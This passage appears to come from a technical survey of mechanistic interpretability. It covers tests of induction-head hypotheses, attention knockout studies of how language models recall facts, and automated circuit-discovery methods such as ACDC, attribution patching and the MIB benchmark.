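Restoring only the path from x to m in the corrupted run had no effect. Omitting that path from an otherwise full hypothesis reduced the effect by 22 per cent. But when the hypothesis omitted the path through h to m, including the path from x to m made no difference. The score applies to a set of paths as a whole, and a researcher cannot divide it among the individual paths.

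### Testing the simple account of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this method to a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. They had used attention patterns to identify one previous token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They ran the model on 100,000 passages of web text and measured the absolute change in loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token) at every token. A hypothesis scores 0 per cent if it does no better than giving both induction heads inputs from an unrelated text, and 100 per cent if it leaves the loss unchanged at every token.

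The first hypothesis was the textbook mechanism, in which an induction head's queries depend only on the current token, its values only on the token it copies, and its keys only on the previous token head. The refined version allowed for first-layer heads that attend to their own position. These heads transform the token at that position, and the induction heads may use the transformed version as well as the original. For the keys, it also limited the previous token head to the token immediately before.

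| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48.7% | 53.3% | 64.1% | 28.2% |
| Refined | 72.6% | 55.8% | 86.2% | 48.6% |

The first three columns each restrict one kind of input and leave the other two unchanged, so their scores are higher than those in the last column. The score for the keys hardly improved, which suggested that the induction heads match more than one preceding token. Allowing a window of three tokens raised the combined score to 55.2 per cent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at the tokens that the hypothesis still predicted badly. Many were names that had appeared earlier in the passage. One of the two heads seemed to copy such names because they were likely to recur, whatever preceded them. Adding the paths that this copying would require raised the score to 73.5 per cent.

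The score of 28.2 per cent shows that the textbook mechanism does not fully describe what these two heads do on ordinary text. It does not show that the mechanism is absent, or that it operates on 28 per cent of the tokens. The rise to 48.6 per cent shows that the added paths carry information that affects the model's predictions. However, some improvement is expected when a hypothesis lists more paths, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the higher score outright only when comparing hypotheses with the same number of paths.

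Even a perfect score would show only that the listed paths are sufficient. If a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, any majority of them explains it completely, although the model uses the rest as well. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would catch this omission because it also compares the circuit and the model after parts of both are knocked out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the absolute difference for each token before averaging, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. Such errors can cancel in the 87 per cent figure for the indirect object circuit, so comparing the two numbers does not establish that this circuit is the better explanation.

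The choice of text affects the score just as strongly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 50-", with numbers from 0 to 100. The model usually predicts a larger number next. When the counterfactual prompt contained a different number, the paths through two heads, 8.8 and 9.1, explained 72.8 per cent of the effect, and the paths through eight heads explained 98.0 per cent. In every test, they treated all routes that avoid the attention heads as important, so these scores don't measure how much the MLP blocks contribute.

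On the same prompts, the model continues with a number 88.1 per cent of the time. Giving all the heads the counterfactual, a different number, left this figure unchanged, while giving them a noisy version of the number reduced it to 26.9 per cent. Patching with noise therefore also identifies heads that recognise the token before the hyphen as a number. The 98.0 per cent covers only the influence of one number on the choice of the next, so the hypothesis can score just as well without the heads that lead the model to expect a number at all.

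## Following a fact from its subject to the answer

As with the prompts about "50-", a model completing a factual prompt has to determine both what kind of answer comes next and which one it is. The relation supplies the kind and the subject supplies which one, and information from both has to reach the last token. When each token position has its own nodes, the only edges between positions come from attention. Blocking attention between two positions in chosen layers can therefore show where information moves between positions, and in which layers.

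### Blocking attention between positions

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) call this intervention attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In each blocked layer, they set the attention scores between the last token and the chosen earlier tokens to minus infinity before normalisation. The corresponding weights become zero, and every head spreads its attention over the remaining tokens. Unlike causal tracing, knockout keeps the prompt clean and tests the effect of removing these connections.

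"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tests how facts reach the last token by blocking its attention to earlier tokens. The test used CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. It blocked attention in nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle to upper layers lowered this probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to all the other tokens before the last one, treated here as the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, in earlier layers. This suggests that the last token takes in the relation first and the subject later.

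When only one subject token was left unblocked in GPT-2 XL, the model usually still made the same prediction if that token was the last of the name. With any other subject token, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 per cent. The information therefore leaves from the last subject token, which is also the early site in the causal traces.

Part of the 60 per cent drop may not be specific to the subject, because blocking the first token of a prompt tends to lower the probability of the answer whatever that token is, and many prompts begin with the subject. When the first token was left unblocked, the largest drop for the subject was 40 per cent, and the two peaks remained in the same order. The peaks also appeared with most other window sizes, although blocking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 XL made no significant difference, perhaps because the model incorporates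 the relation over several layers.

A more serious limit, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge, is that information may have crossed between token positions before the blocked layers. They reply that blocking a range of layers makes this less likely, and that the connections they were looking for are critical even if some information leaks past them. This reply is convincing for the drops they found in the answer's probability, because leakage can hide a route but is unlikely to produce a large drop. It is less convincing where blocking had little effect, since the information may have crossed earlier or may still cross later.

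Subject information can also reach the last token indirectly. A relation token may attend to the subject, and the last token may then attend to the relation token. Blocking the relation tokens would also cut off this subject information, so the earlier drop may not be due to the relation alone.

### Enrichment at the last subject token

Geva and colleagues next examined what information the last subject token's hidden state contains by the time the model uses it at the last token of the prompt. They multiplied this hidden state by the matrix that normally turns the final state into next-token scores, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", the top 50 at a late layer of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark".

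To measure this over many subjects, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject and removed common words and very short tokens. This left about 1,150 candidate attributes per subject for GPT-2 XL, about 2 per cent of the model's vocabulary. The attribute rate is the share of the top 50 tokens in this set. At the last subject token, it rises through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, well above the rate at the other positions they tested. The average of the subject's token embeddings scores only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 XL, so most of these associations cannot be read from the embeddings.

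They then set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP blocks or attention layers at this token to zero and measured the attribute rate at layer 40. Removing early MLP blocks reduced the rate by about 88 per cent, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent. This is their evidence that early MLP blocks enrich the subject's representation with many attributes, which is the first of their three steps.

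Like the measure in the Qwen study, the attribute rate doesn't show that the model has the specific fact requested in the prompt. Reading a hidden state through the output matrix is also an approximation, especially in early layers, where the state may hold the same information in another form. Geva and colleagues doubt that approximation error explains the whole rise in the attribute rate, because the rate keeps increasing in the last layers, where the approximation is better.

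### Extraction by attention heads

The evidence for the second step, in which the relation reaches the last token, is the earlier of the two knockout peaks. For the third step, Geva and colleagues converted what each attention layer adds at the last token into vocabulary scores in the same way. They counted an extraction event whenever the top-scoring token was the model's final answer. At least one attention layer produced such an event for 68.2 per cent of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31.3 per cent for the MLP blocks. Most of the events occurred in the upper layers, where blocking the subject had impaired the model's predictions most.

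Blocking the last token's attention to the subject tokens reduced the extraction rate for attention from 68.2 to 30.2 per cent. Blocking its attention to all non-subject tokens, including itself, reduced the rate to 31.5 per cent, or to 42.1 per cent if it could still attend to itself. When it could attend only to itself and the last subject token, the rate was 44.4 per cent. These two positions therefore support a large part of the extraction, but much of it depends on the rest of the prompt.

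At the extraction events, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation but first in the output of the attention layer, so the heads do not simply pass on the subject's most prominent attribute. A few very low rankings could dominate this average, but it still suggests that attention often raises the answer's rank considerably. Extraction also depends on enrichment. Giving the attention layers an earlier, less enriched version of the subject's representation lowered the extraction rate by up to half, while the same change at the other positions had a weaker effect.

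Some attention heads store associations in their own weights, as well as moving knowledge that MLP blocks supply. Geva and colleagues multiplied the embedding of a subject token by a head's value and output matrices, then checked whether the answer was among the ten tokens that best matched the result. They found a head that mapped the subject to the answer in this way for 30.2 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. One head maps "iPod" to "Apple". Seven heads extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their weights contain hundreds of mappings.

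These findings complicate the view that MLP blocks store facts and heads only copy them, because a head that turns "iPod" into "Apple" can add information that its input lacks. It is less clear how much the heads contribute in practice, because the calculation uses the bare embedding, while in a real run the heads read an enriched representation that may already contain "Apple". Some of the mappings are also broad associations. One frequent head links "Sven" to "Swedish" and "Yuan" to "Chinese", which would help the model guess from a person's name as much as recall a fact about that person.

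### Adding up the subject and the relation

In Geva and colleagues' third step, the last token uses the relation to pick one attribute from the subject's representation. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) describes a simpler process, in which several components each raise the scores of a set of plausible answers, and the right answer is the one that appears in most of the sets.

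They studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They kept a prompt if the right answer was among the ten highest logits, though it usually ranked first. To measure contributions, they used direct logit attribution, which converts one component's output at the last token into the amounts it adds to the logits. Since a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, they could split it further:

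contribution of token k through head j = w(k) · v(k) · O · U

Here w(k) is head j's attention weight from the last position to token k, v(k) is the value vector at that token, O is the head's output matrix and U is the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. The formula leaves out layer normalisation. They summed these contributions separately over the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. They called a head a subject head for a given relation if the subject's average contribution to the right answer was more than ten times the relation's, and a relation head if the relation's was more than ten times the subject's. Heads in between are mixed.

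| Component, acting at the last token | Reads from | Raises the logits of |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Subject | Attributes of the subject, such as "Italy" or "Rome" |
| Relation heads | Relation | Many possible answers, such as "Italy" or "Spain" |
| Mixed heads | Both | Answers of both kinds, and the right one most |
| MLP blocks | The last token's own state | Many possible answers to the relation |

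Subject heads raise the score of an attribute of the subject even when the prompt asks for something else. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads raise the scores of much the same countries or sports whatever the subject is, and patching the leading relation heads did not reduce performance on average. Words from both sets appear in the model's output. For the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" ranks first, followed by "Albania", another country, and "Rome", another attribute of the Colosseum.

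These components can produce the answer together without any one of them finding it alone. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of a model that tests whether a number is divisible by six. One part adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by three, and the score for "no" is fixed at 1.5. "Yes" therefore scores higher only when both parts contribute. The final conversion into probabilities is exponential, so a small lead in the summed scores becomes a large lead in probability. If subject heads add three logits each to "Italy" and "Rome", and relation heads add three each to "Italy" and "Spain", then "Italy" leads each of the other two by three logits, which makes it about 20 times as probable as either.

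A logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain" would hide the effect of the relation heads, which raise both logits. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the circuit for indirect objects, because comparing "Mary" with "John" leaves out how GPT-2 small predicts that a name should follow.

Direct logit attribution uses an ordinary run, so it avoids the problem of unnatural inputs. However, it measures only what a component writes straight to the output, not its effects through later components. An early MLP block that enriches the subject could be essential and still have almost no direct attribution. Chughtai and colleagues do not claim to have found every mechanism or to know how much each one matters, and they call the boundary between mixed heads and the other two types fuzzy. They also found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, though their preliminary results suggest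 that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### The order in which relation and subject arrive

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied the last token's hidden state from one prompt into another to test whether the relation or the entity reaches that token first. Suppose the model is completing a prompt about the capital of France and receives the last token's state from a prompt about the language of France. If it then answers "French", that state determines which relation the model applies. If a state from a prompt about the capital of Japan makes it answer "Tokyo", the state also determines the entity. Agarwal used eight kinds of prompt, including capitals, plurals and chemical symbols, and tested every other layer. The relation or entity counts as having arrived at the first tested layer where copying succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time, provided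 it also does so at the next tested layer.

| Model | Layers | Relation arrives | Entity arrives | Gap | Gap with a 50 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

The relation came first in every model and at every threshold from 20 to 50 per cent, but the size of the gap depends on the threshold. One control used a prompt about the language of Japan. Its state in the middle layers usually made the model answer "French" for France, at a peak rate of 79 to 86 per cent, and seldom "Japanese". The state in those layers carries the request for a language without a particular answer.

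In the early and middle layers, copying the state at the entity's token changed the answer in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, while copying the last token's state changed it in only about 2.4 per cent. In the late layers, the pattern reversed. As in the traces, the architecture largely determines the results in the earliest and latest layers. The new finding is the layer at which the answer switches from depending on the entity token's state to depending on the last token's. This layer was close to the one where information about the entity arrived in the first test.

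Knockout gives a less consistent order. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) marked by hand the words that express the relation, whereas Geva and colleagues had counted every token outside the subject as part of it. Blocking the relation and blocking the subject both impaired the answer in layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts. The two methods measure different things, because a relation can begin to control the answer before all of its information has reached the last token.

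Saynova and colleagues repeated the knockout in GPT-2 XL on their separate sets of recalled facts, guesses, heuristics and generic text. For exact recall, blocking the subject lowered the probability by 80 per cent, more than in the original sample, but blocking the other tokens in early layers lowered it by only 15 per cent. The two drops were 40 and 50 per cent for guesses, and 7 and 50 per cent for generic text. For heuristics, blocking the subject made almost no difference. They conclude that the original drop of up to 45 per cent from blocking the relation is probably an average over recall and guesswork.

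All these prompts begin with the subject, so blocking it also blocks the first token. That probably doesn't explain the 80 per cent loss, since the generic sentences also begin with their subject and lost only 7 per cent. The model may still use the relation despite its low figure, because the experiment leaves the last token in place. In a prompt such as "[name] was born in", that token is "in", which may be enough to indicate that the answer is a location.

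### Prompts that give the relation first

Word order matters because each position in these models has access only to itself and earlier positions. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model processes "Colosseum" without access to the relation, so the MLP blocks must add the same information there whatever relation follows. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes first, so the model could begin to single out "German" at the name.

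Geva and colleagues split their prompts by whether the subject or the relation came first, and found that subject information crossed to the last token in the same range of layers in both groups. Blocking the relation did more damage, over more layers, when it came first. They attribute this to the effect of the first token, which then belongs to the relation. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) write in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that when the relation follows the subject, the model can also enrich and extract at the relation tokens and at the end of the prompt. They base this on earlier work, as their own experiments look for minimal sets of layers. Similarly, Choe and colleagues found in all their models that restoring the token right after a single-token subject had a larger effect, possibly because a one-token name gives the model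 too few positions in which to build up its representation.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, provide the most direct evidence that earlier text changes what the subject's representation contains. Their prompts begin with a year. For example, the right answer to "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is "Real Madrid", but if the year is 2020, it is "Juventus". In four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they copied the state of the last subject token from one year's prompt into the other's. This strengthened the answer for the copied year, weakened the answer for the original year, and hardly affected the right answers for other years. An average "year" signal taken from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The subject's representation is therefore not a fixed list of attributes,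 at least when the text before it narrows the question.

Niwa and colleagues' experiments also bear on whether the relation selects an attribute or merely adds to the sum. Changing the relation affected which heads attended to the subject far more than changing the year did. They then selected the 10 per cent of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation, and removed only what these heads carried from the last subject token to the end of the prompt. This changed the originally correct next-token prediction in 52 to 67 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. Removing equally large contributions from random heads in the same layers changed it in 8 to 12 per cent.

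This is good evidence for selection, since the relation influences which heads deliver the subject's information. It is also consistent with the additive account, in which subject heads may depend on the relation through their attention. The two accounts differ mainly in how much this selection contributes to the answer, which neither study measures. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) splits attention by head and source token in a similar way. Agarwal cites it for the finding that a linear classifier can identify the relation comparatively well from each head's contribution.

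Niwa and colleagues put the year before the subject throughout. In English, putting it after the subject while keeping the answer last would have changed the construction or produced unusual sentences. Their results therefore do not isolate the effect of word order.

### Recall at the last token

The year can also reach the answer without passing through the subject, because the last token can attend to it directly. To test this route, Niwa and colleagues took the information that attention carries from the year to the last token and transferred it between prompts. This recovered 37 to 49 per cent of the difference in the answers' logits, but at most 1 per cent when the MLP blocks at the last token were frozen. Those blocks therefore turn the year into a preference for one club over another, whereas in Pythia-2.8b they mostly raised the logits of every possible answer to the relation.

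The effects of the two routes are nearly additive. When only the subject and the last token could attend to the year, the gain in logit difference was within 5 per cent of the sum of the gains from each route alone in three models, and differed from it by 7 per cent in the fourth. The route through the subject supplied 64 to 75 per cent of that sum for questions about political offices, but only 20 to 46 per cent for questions about sports teams.

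This experiment also measures the indirect routes that Geva and colleagues' knockout could not exclude. Niwa and colleagues blocked the year in all layers, so its information could not get through in an earlier layer. The two routes together produced 69 to 90 per cent of the gain in the unmodified model, and the rest required other tokens to receive information from the year as well.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) argue that patching activations cannot show whether a component looks up a fact or passes it on, because replacing a hidden state also erases everything earlier components had written there. They trained models on new facts, such as which actors appeared together in invented films. They then ran the original model but swapped in the trained weights at chosen token positions, so the activations at all other positions still came from the original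 weights.

Nief and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-2 XL. In all four, using the trained weights only at the first actor's name and the last token nearly restored the trained model's performance. Using them everywhere else gave accuracy close to zero. In some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough. If only the last token uses the trained weights, the actor's representation cannot contain the new fact, so the model must retrieve it at the last token. Nief and colleagues traced this late recall partly to MLP blocks in the final layers, which needed weights trained on the specific facts. The attention weights needed training only on the same kind of task.

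That is a clear exception to the three steps, in which the fact is already present at the subject. The exception may be less common for facts learned in the model's original training, since brief fine-tuning on templated sentences could store facts differently.

### Other architectures and false answers

Information also moves from the subject to the end of the prompt in models other than GPT. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) blocked this flow to the last token in two generations of Mamba models. Blocking it in the later intermediate layers notably lowered the probability of the right answer, as in GPT-2. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used 194 prompts to test a masked diffusion model, restoring hidden states at the subject and at the masked position of the answer. Restoring the subject had the larger effect until about layer 25,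 and the masked position took over between layers 25 and 28.

A model can also use this route to produce a false answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured how much attention adds from the subject to the last token in LLaMA-3-8B. In the middle layers, this contribution was large both for correct answers and for wrong answers that the model associates with the subject, and consistently lower for wrong answers with no such association. A strong flow from the subject therefore indicates that the model is using its associations with the subject, which may be false.

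## Searching the graph automatically for the circuit behind a fact

Geva, Chughtai, Niwa and their colleagues decided in advance which routes to test, such as attention from the last token to the subject. Searching the whole graph avoids having to choose routes first, but it is slow. Patching one edge takes a forward pass for every prompt, so testing GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges on 100 prompts takes about 3.2 million passes. Finer graphs take far longer to search. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion nodes on a 1,024-token prompt if every neuron at every position is a node.

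### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. The researcher still chooses the prompts, a counterfactual prompt for each, the nodes of the graph and a threshold. The algorithm, called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), then works backwards from the output:

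1. Start with the full graph and sort the nodes so that the output comes first.
2. At the current node, temporarily remove one incoming edge by giving it the value it has on the counterfactual prompt.
3. Measure how far the next-token probabilities of the reduced graph are from those of the full model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and positive for all others.
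4. If the removal raised the divergence by less than the threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

Each edge is tested in the graph left by the earlier tests, so the order can matter. In the toy model, suppose the algorithm removes an edge if doing so increases the output's distance from the clean value of 9 by less than 2.5. At the output node, it removes only the edge from x, which adds 2 to the distance. At the MLP block, if it tests the edge from h first, removing that edge would add 3, so it keeps the edge. It then removes the edge from x, which adds 2. If it tests the edge from x first, removing that edge also adds 2, but removing the edge from h then adds only 1, so it removes both. The circuit's final output is 5 with the first order and 4 with the second. Conmy and colleagues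 report that the order affected their results in one case.

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 small with the prompts about the years of a war and got a circuit of 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The search was less dependable on other tasks. It did better with the KL divergence than with the logit difference on the sentences about Mary and John, but the task-specific metric worked well on a task about Python documentation. In two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC performed poorly when it replaced activations with counterfactual values but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

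ACDC also tends to miss components that make the right answer less likely. It did not recover the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference, and it recovered them with the KL divergence only at very small thresholds. The hand-found circuit for indirect objects has 1,041 edges in this graph. These comparisons treat hand-found circuits as correct, but Conmy and colleagues expect such circuits to include unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

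### Estimating every effect from one gradient

A gradient gives the rate at which the outcome changes with each number inside the model, and one backward pass computes it for all of them. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses it to estimate the effect of every patch at once. If a is an activation in the clean run and a′ the same activation in the corrupted run, then

- **for a node:** estimated effect = (a − a′) · gradient of the outcome with respect to the activation
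- **for an edge:** estimated effect = (z − z′) · gradient of the outcome with respect to the receiver's input

where z and z′ are the sender's outputs in the two runs. Nanda takes the gradient in the corrupted run, so the formulas estimate the gain from restoring. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass the gradients, after which each estimate is only a multiplication and a sum. For every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda puts the speed-up over real patching at about 30,000 times. The estimate is decent for small activations such as the output of one head, but bad for large ones such as the whole residual stream.

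In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied attribution patching to edges and called the method edge attribution patching. They use the gradient from the clean run to estimate the effect of removing each edge, then keep the edges with the largest absolute estimates.

In the toy model, the gradient estimates are wrong in both directions because the MLP block does nothing until its input exceeds 3. The block is inactive in the corrupted run, so the gradient at h reflects only the direct route to the output and equals 1. Since h rises from 0 to 4, the estimated gain is 4, but the real gain is 5. The last column of the table uses the average gradient over the whole change instead of the gradient at the starting point.

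| Intervention | Real change in output | Gradient at the start | Estimate | Average gradient | Estimate from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore h | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Remove h | −7 | 2 | −8 | 1.75 | −7 |
| Restore edge h to m | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Remove edge h to m | −3 | 1 | −4 | 0.75 | −3 |

As h rises from 0 to 4 with x at 0, the gradient is 1 for the first three quarters of the route and 2 for the last quarter, so the average is 1.25. Multiplying the average gradient by the change in h always gives the correct effect for a single intervention, because adding up the slope along a route gives the total change along it.

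In the small model that handles the documentation task, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the real patching effects and, judging by the fitted line, were about twice as large as they should have been. For the edges with the worst estimates, the outcome changed quickly at first and then levelled off, as it does when h is removed from the toy model. Even so, edge attribution patching matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Running ACDC afterwards, on only the edges that edge attribution patching had kept, improved the match further.

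Edge attribution patching cannot use the KL divergence to the unmodified model as its metric. In the clean run this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero.

### Averaging over a route

Methods that average the gradient are called integrated gradients, and they differ in the path they average along. One version moves the activations from their corrupted to their clean values, one layer at a time, as in the last column of the table. The compute it needs grows with the number of layers. Hanna and colleagues instead move the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in a few steps and recompute all activations at each step.

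In the toy model, the second version raises x from 0 to 2, and h rises with it from 0 to 4. The MLP block is active for the second half of the route, so the average gradient at h is 1.5 and h's score is 6. This score lies between the gain of 5 from restoring h and the loss of 7 from removing it. The edge scores are 2 from x to the output, 4 from h to the output, 1 from x to m, and 2 from h to m, which add up to the total effect of 9. The edge from x to m has no effect when restored alone, but its score is a share of the joint effect of x and h.

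This may help explain why the circuits built from Hanna and colleagues' scores are highly faithful even though the scores do not closely match real patching effects. They also found that a few steps are enough. One step is the same as edge attribution patching, and two steps still gave an unfaithful circuit for the prompts about years. With three or more, the circuits were about equally faithful on all three tasks they tried. They chose five, although the usual advice for integrated gradients is 20 to 300.

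If a search checks its best candidates by actual patching, overestimating a component's effect wastes only a little time. Wrongly scoring a component near zero is worse, because the search never returns to it. Kramár and colleagues found two causes of such misses.

Saturated attention is the more common of the two in the Pythia-12B example they plot. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.999 because its score exceeds the alternative's by 7. If the corrupted prompt reverses the difference to −7, the weight drops to 0.001. But at the original difference of 7, the weight barely responds to small changes in the score, so the gradient predicts a drop of only about 0.013. The edge from h to m in the toy model has a score of zero for the same reason. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and use the gradient only for everything after them.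 For all heads together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a node's direct effect on the outcome and its effect through later layers. If the first is 1.0 and the second is −0.9, the total is 0.1, and a 10 per cent error in the second can reduce the total to 0.01. The remedy is to repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time ignoring the gradient through that layer, and to average the absolute estimates. A node whose two effects nearly cancel then gets a large score in the passes that leave out one of them. Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP\*. To check for nodes it still misses, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the low-scoring nodes together and use the results to bound how large a missed effect could be.

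### A circuit for "The official language of France is French"

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, used the ACDC software to search for circuits behind facts, mainly in GPT-2 Medium. They tested each edge by setting it to zero and measuring the drop in the log-probability of the right answer:

score of an edge = log p(answer, full graph) − log p(answer, graph without the edge)

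The researchers removed an edge if its score was below a threshold, and they tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. One search took a day or two on one graphics processor. They built a circuit for each of 14 kinds of knowledge from examples that the model already got right, then ran the circuit alone on other examples. They counted a prediction as right if the correct answer was among the ten most probable tokens.

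| Kind of knowledge | Edges | Circuit, examples used to find it | Full model, new examples | Circuit, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Native language of a person | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Colour of a fruit's inside | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
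| Average of all 14 | | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Yao and colleagues state only that the circuits keep less than 10 per cent of the original graph, but the real share seems to be much smaller. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 16 heads. The counting method used for GPT-2 small gives it 231,877 edges, or 80,965 if a head's queries, keys and values count as one input. Even of the smaller total, 329 edges are only 0.4 per cent. Random circuits of the same size never put the right answer in the top ten.

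The circuit for languages scores far above the full model on new examples. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components add noise that hides the knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the search always removes edges that lower the answer's probability, because their scores are negative. The remaining circuit is therefore selected to favour the answer, and can easily do so more strongly than the full model does. The top-ten criterion is also lenient for languages, because a circuit that raises the probability of every common language would often pass without using the country. The scores are good evidence that some of these small graphs are enough to produce an answer of the right kind, but weak evidence that they reproduce how the model arrives at it.

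The analysis of the French example is more informative about the subject's part. Yao and colleagues converted each component's output into vocabulary scores, much as Geva and colleagues did, and described these steps at the last token:

- Head 14.13 attends to the relation, and its output favours words such as "language".
- Head 14.7 attends to "France". Its output already favours "French", and it has edges both to MLP block 17 and directly to the output.
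- MLP block 17 receives input from both heads and from head 15.0. After this block, "French" is the top token in the residual stream.
- Heads 18.14 and 20.6, one reading the relation and the other the subject, raise its probability further.

This resembles the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues, in which separate heads handle the subject and the relation. When Yao and colleagues removed the head that reads the subject, the probabilities of "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" rose, so the model was still predicting a language but had less information about which one. When they removed the relation head, the probabilities of "a" and "that" rose instead.

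Other researchers had proposed that such heads carry only the subject's name to the last token, where an MLP block turns "France" into "French". The evidence here suggests that the head extracts the answer itself, since the probability of "France" stays near zero at that position in the relevant layers. How much the head and the MLP block each contribute is still uncertain, because the MLP block clearly adds to the answer and the conversion into vocabulary scores is approximate. Yao and colleagues hypothesise that head 7.14, which attends to the relation and raises the scores of tokens such as "Arabic", leads head 14.7 to attend to the country.

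The same approach suggests how a wrong answer arises. For "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" build up before layer 15. An attention head in that layer then extracts "Malaysian", and the later layers do not correct the error.

### How the search methods compare

To compare search methods on equal terms, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a benchmark with fixed prompts and counterfactuals. A method ranks the edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking, starting with 0.1 per cent of the graph. For each circuit C it computes

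f(C) = (d(C) − d(empty)) / (d(model) − d(empty))

where d is the logit difference and the empty circuit has counterfactual values everywhere. A value of 1 means that the circuit gives the answer the same lead as the full model does. The distance score averages the gap between f and 1 over all sizes, so lower is better. A separate performance score averages f itself and rewards circuits that favour the right answer, however strongly.

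The last column below shows results for a small model that the researchers trained to use a known circuit. Each value is the chance that an edge in this circuit ranks above an edge outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, easy science questions | Known circuit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
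| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution, averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| Edge attribution, averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Node attribution | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Averaging over inputs, the method of Hanna and colleagues, does best overall. Surprisingly, real patching, which the other methods only approximate, ranks the edges badly in Qwen and in the model with the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that they had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many well. If so, an estimate that spreads the credit for joint effects, as in the toy model, may be more useful than an exact measurement of each edge alone.

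Node methods do poorly partly because the benchmark measures a circuit's size in edges. Including a head counts as including all its outgoing edges, so a circuit of whole nodes reaches the size limit quickly.

The benchmark's circuit tasks cover arithmetic, the sentences about names, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions. None of them is plain factual recall. The science questions come closest, and the distances are larger there, at 0.18 or more for every method on the harder set.

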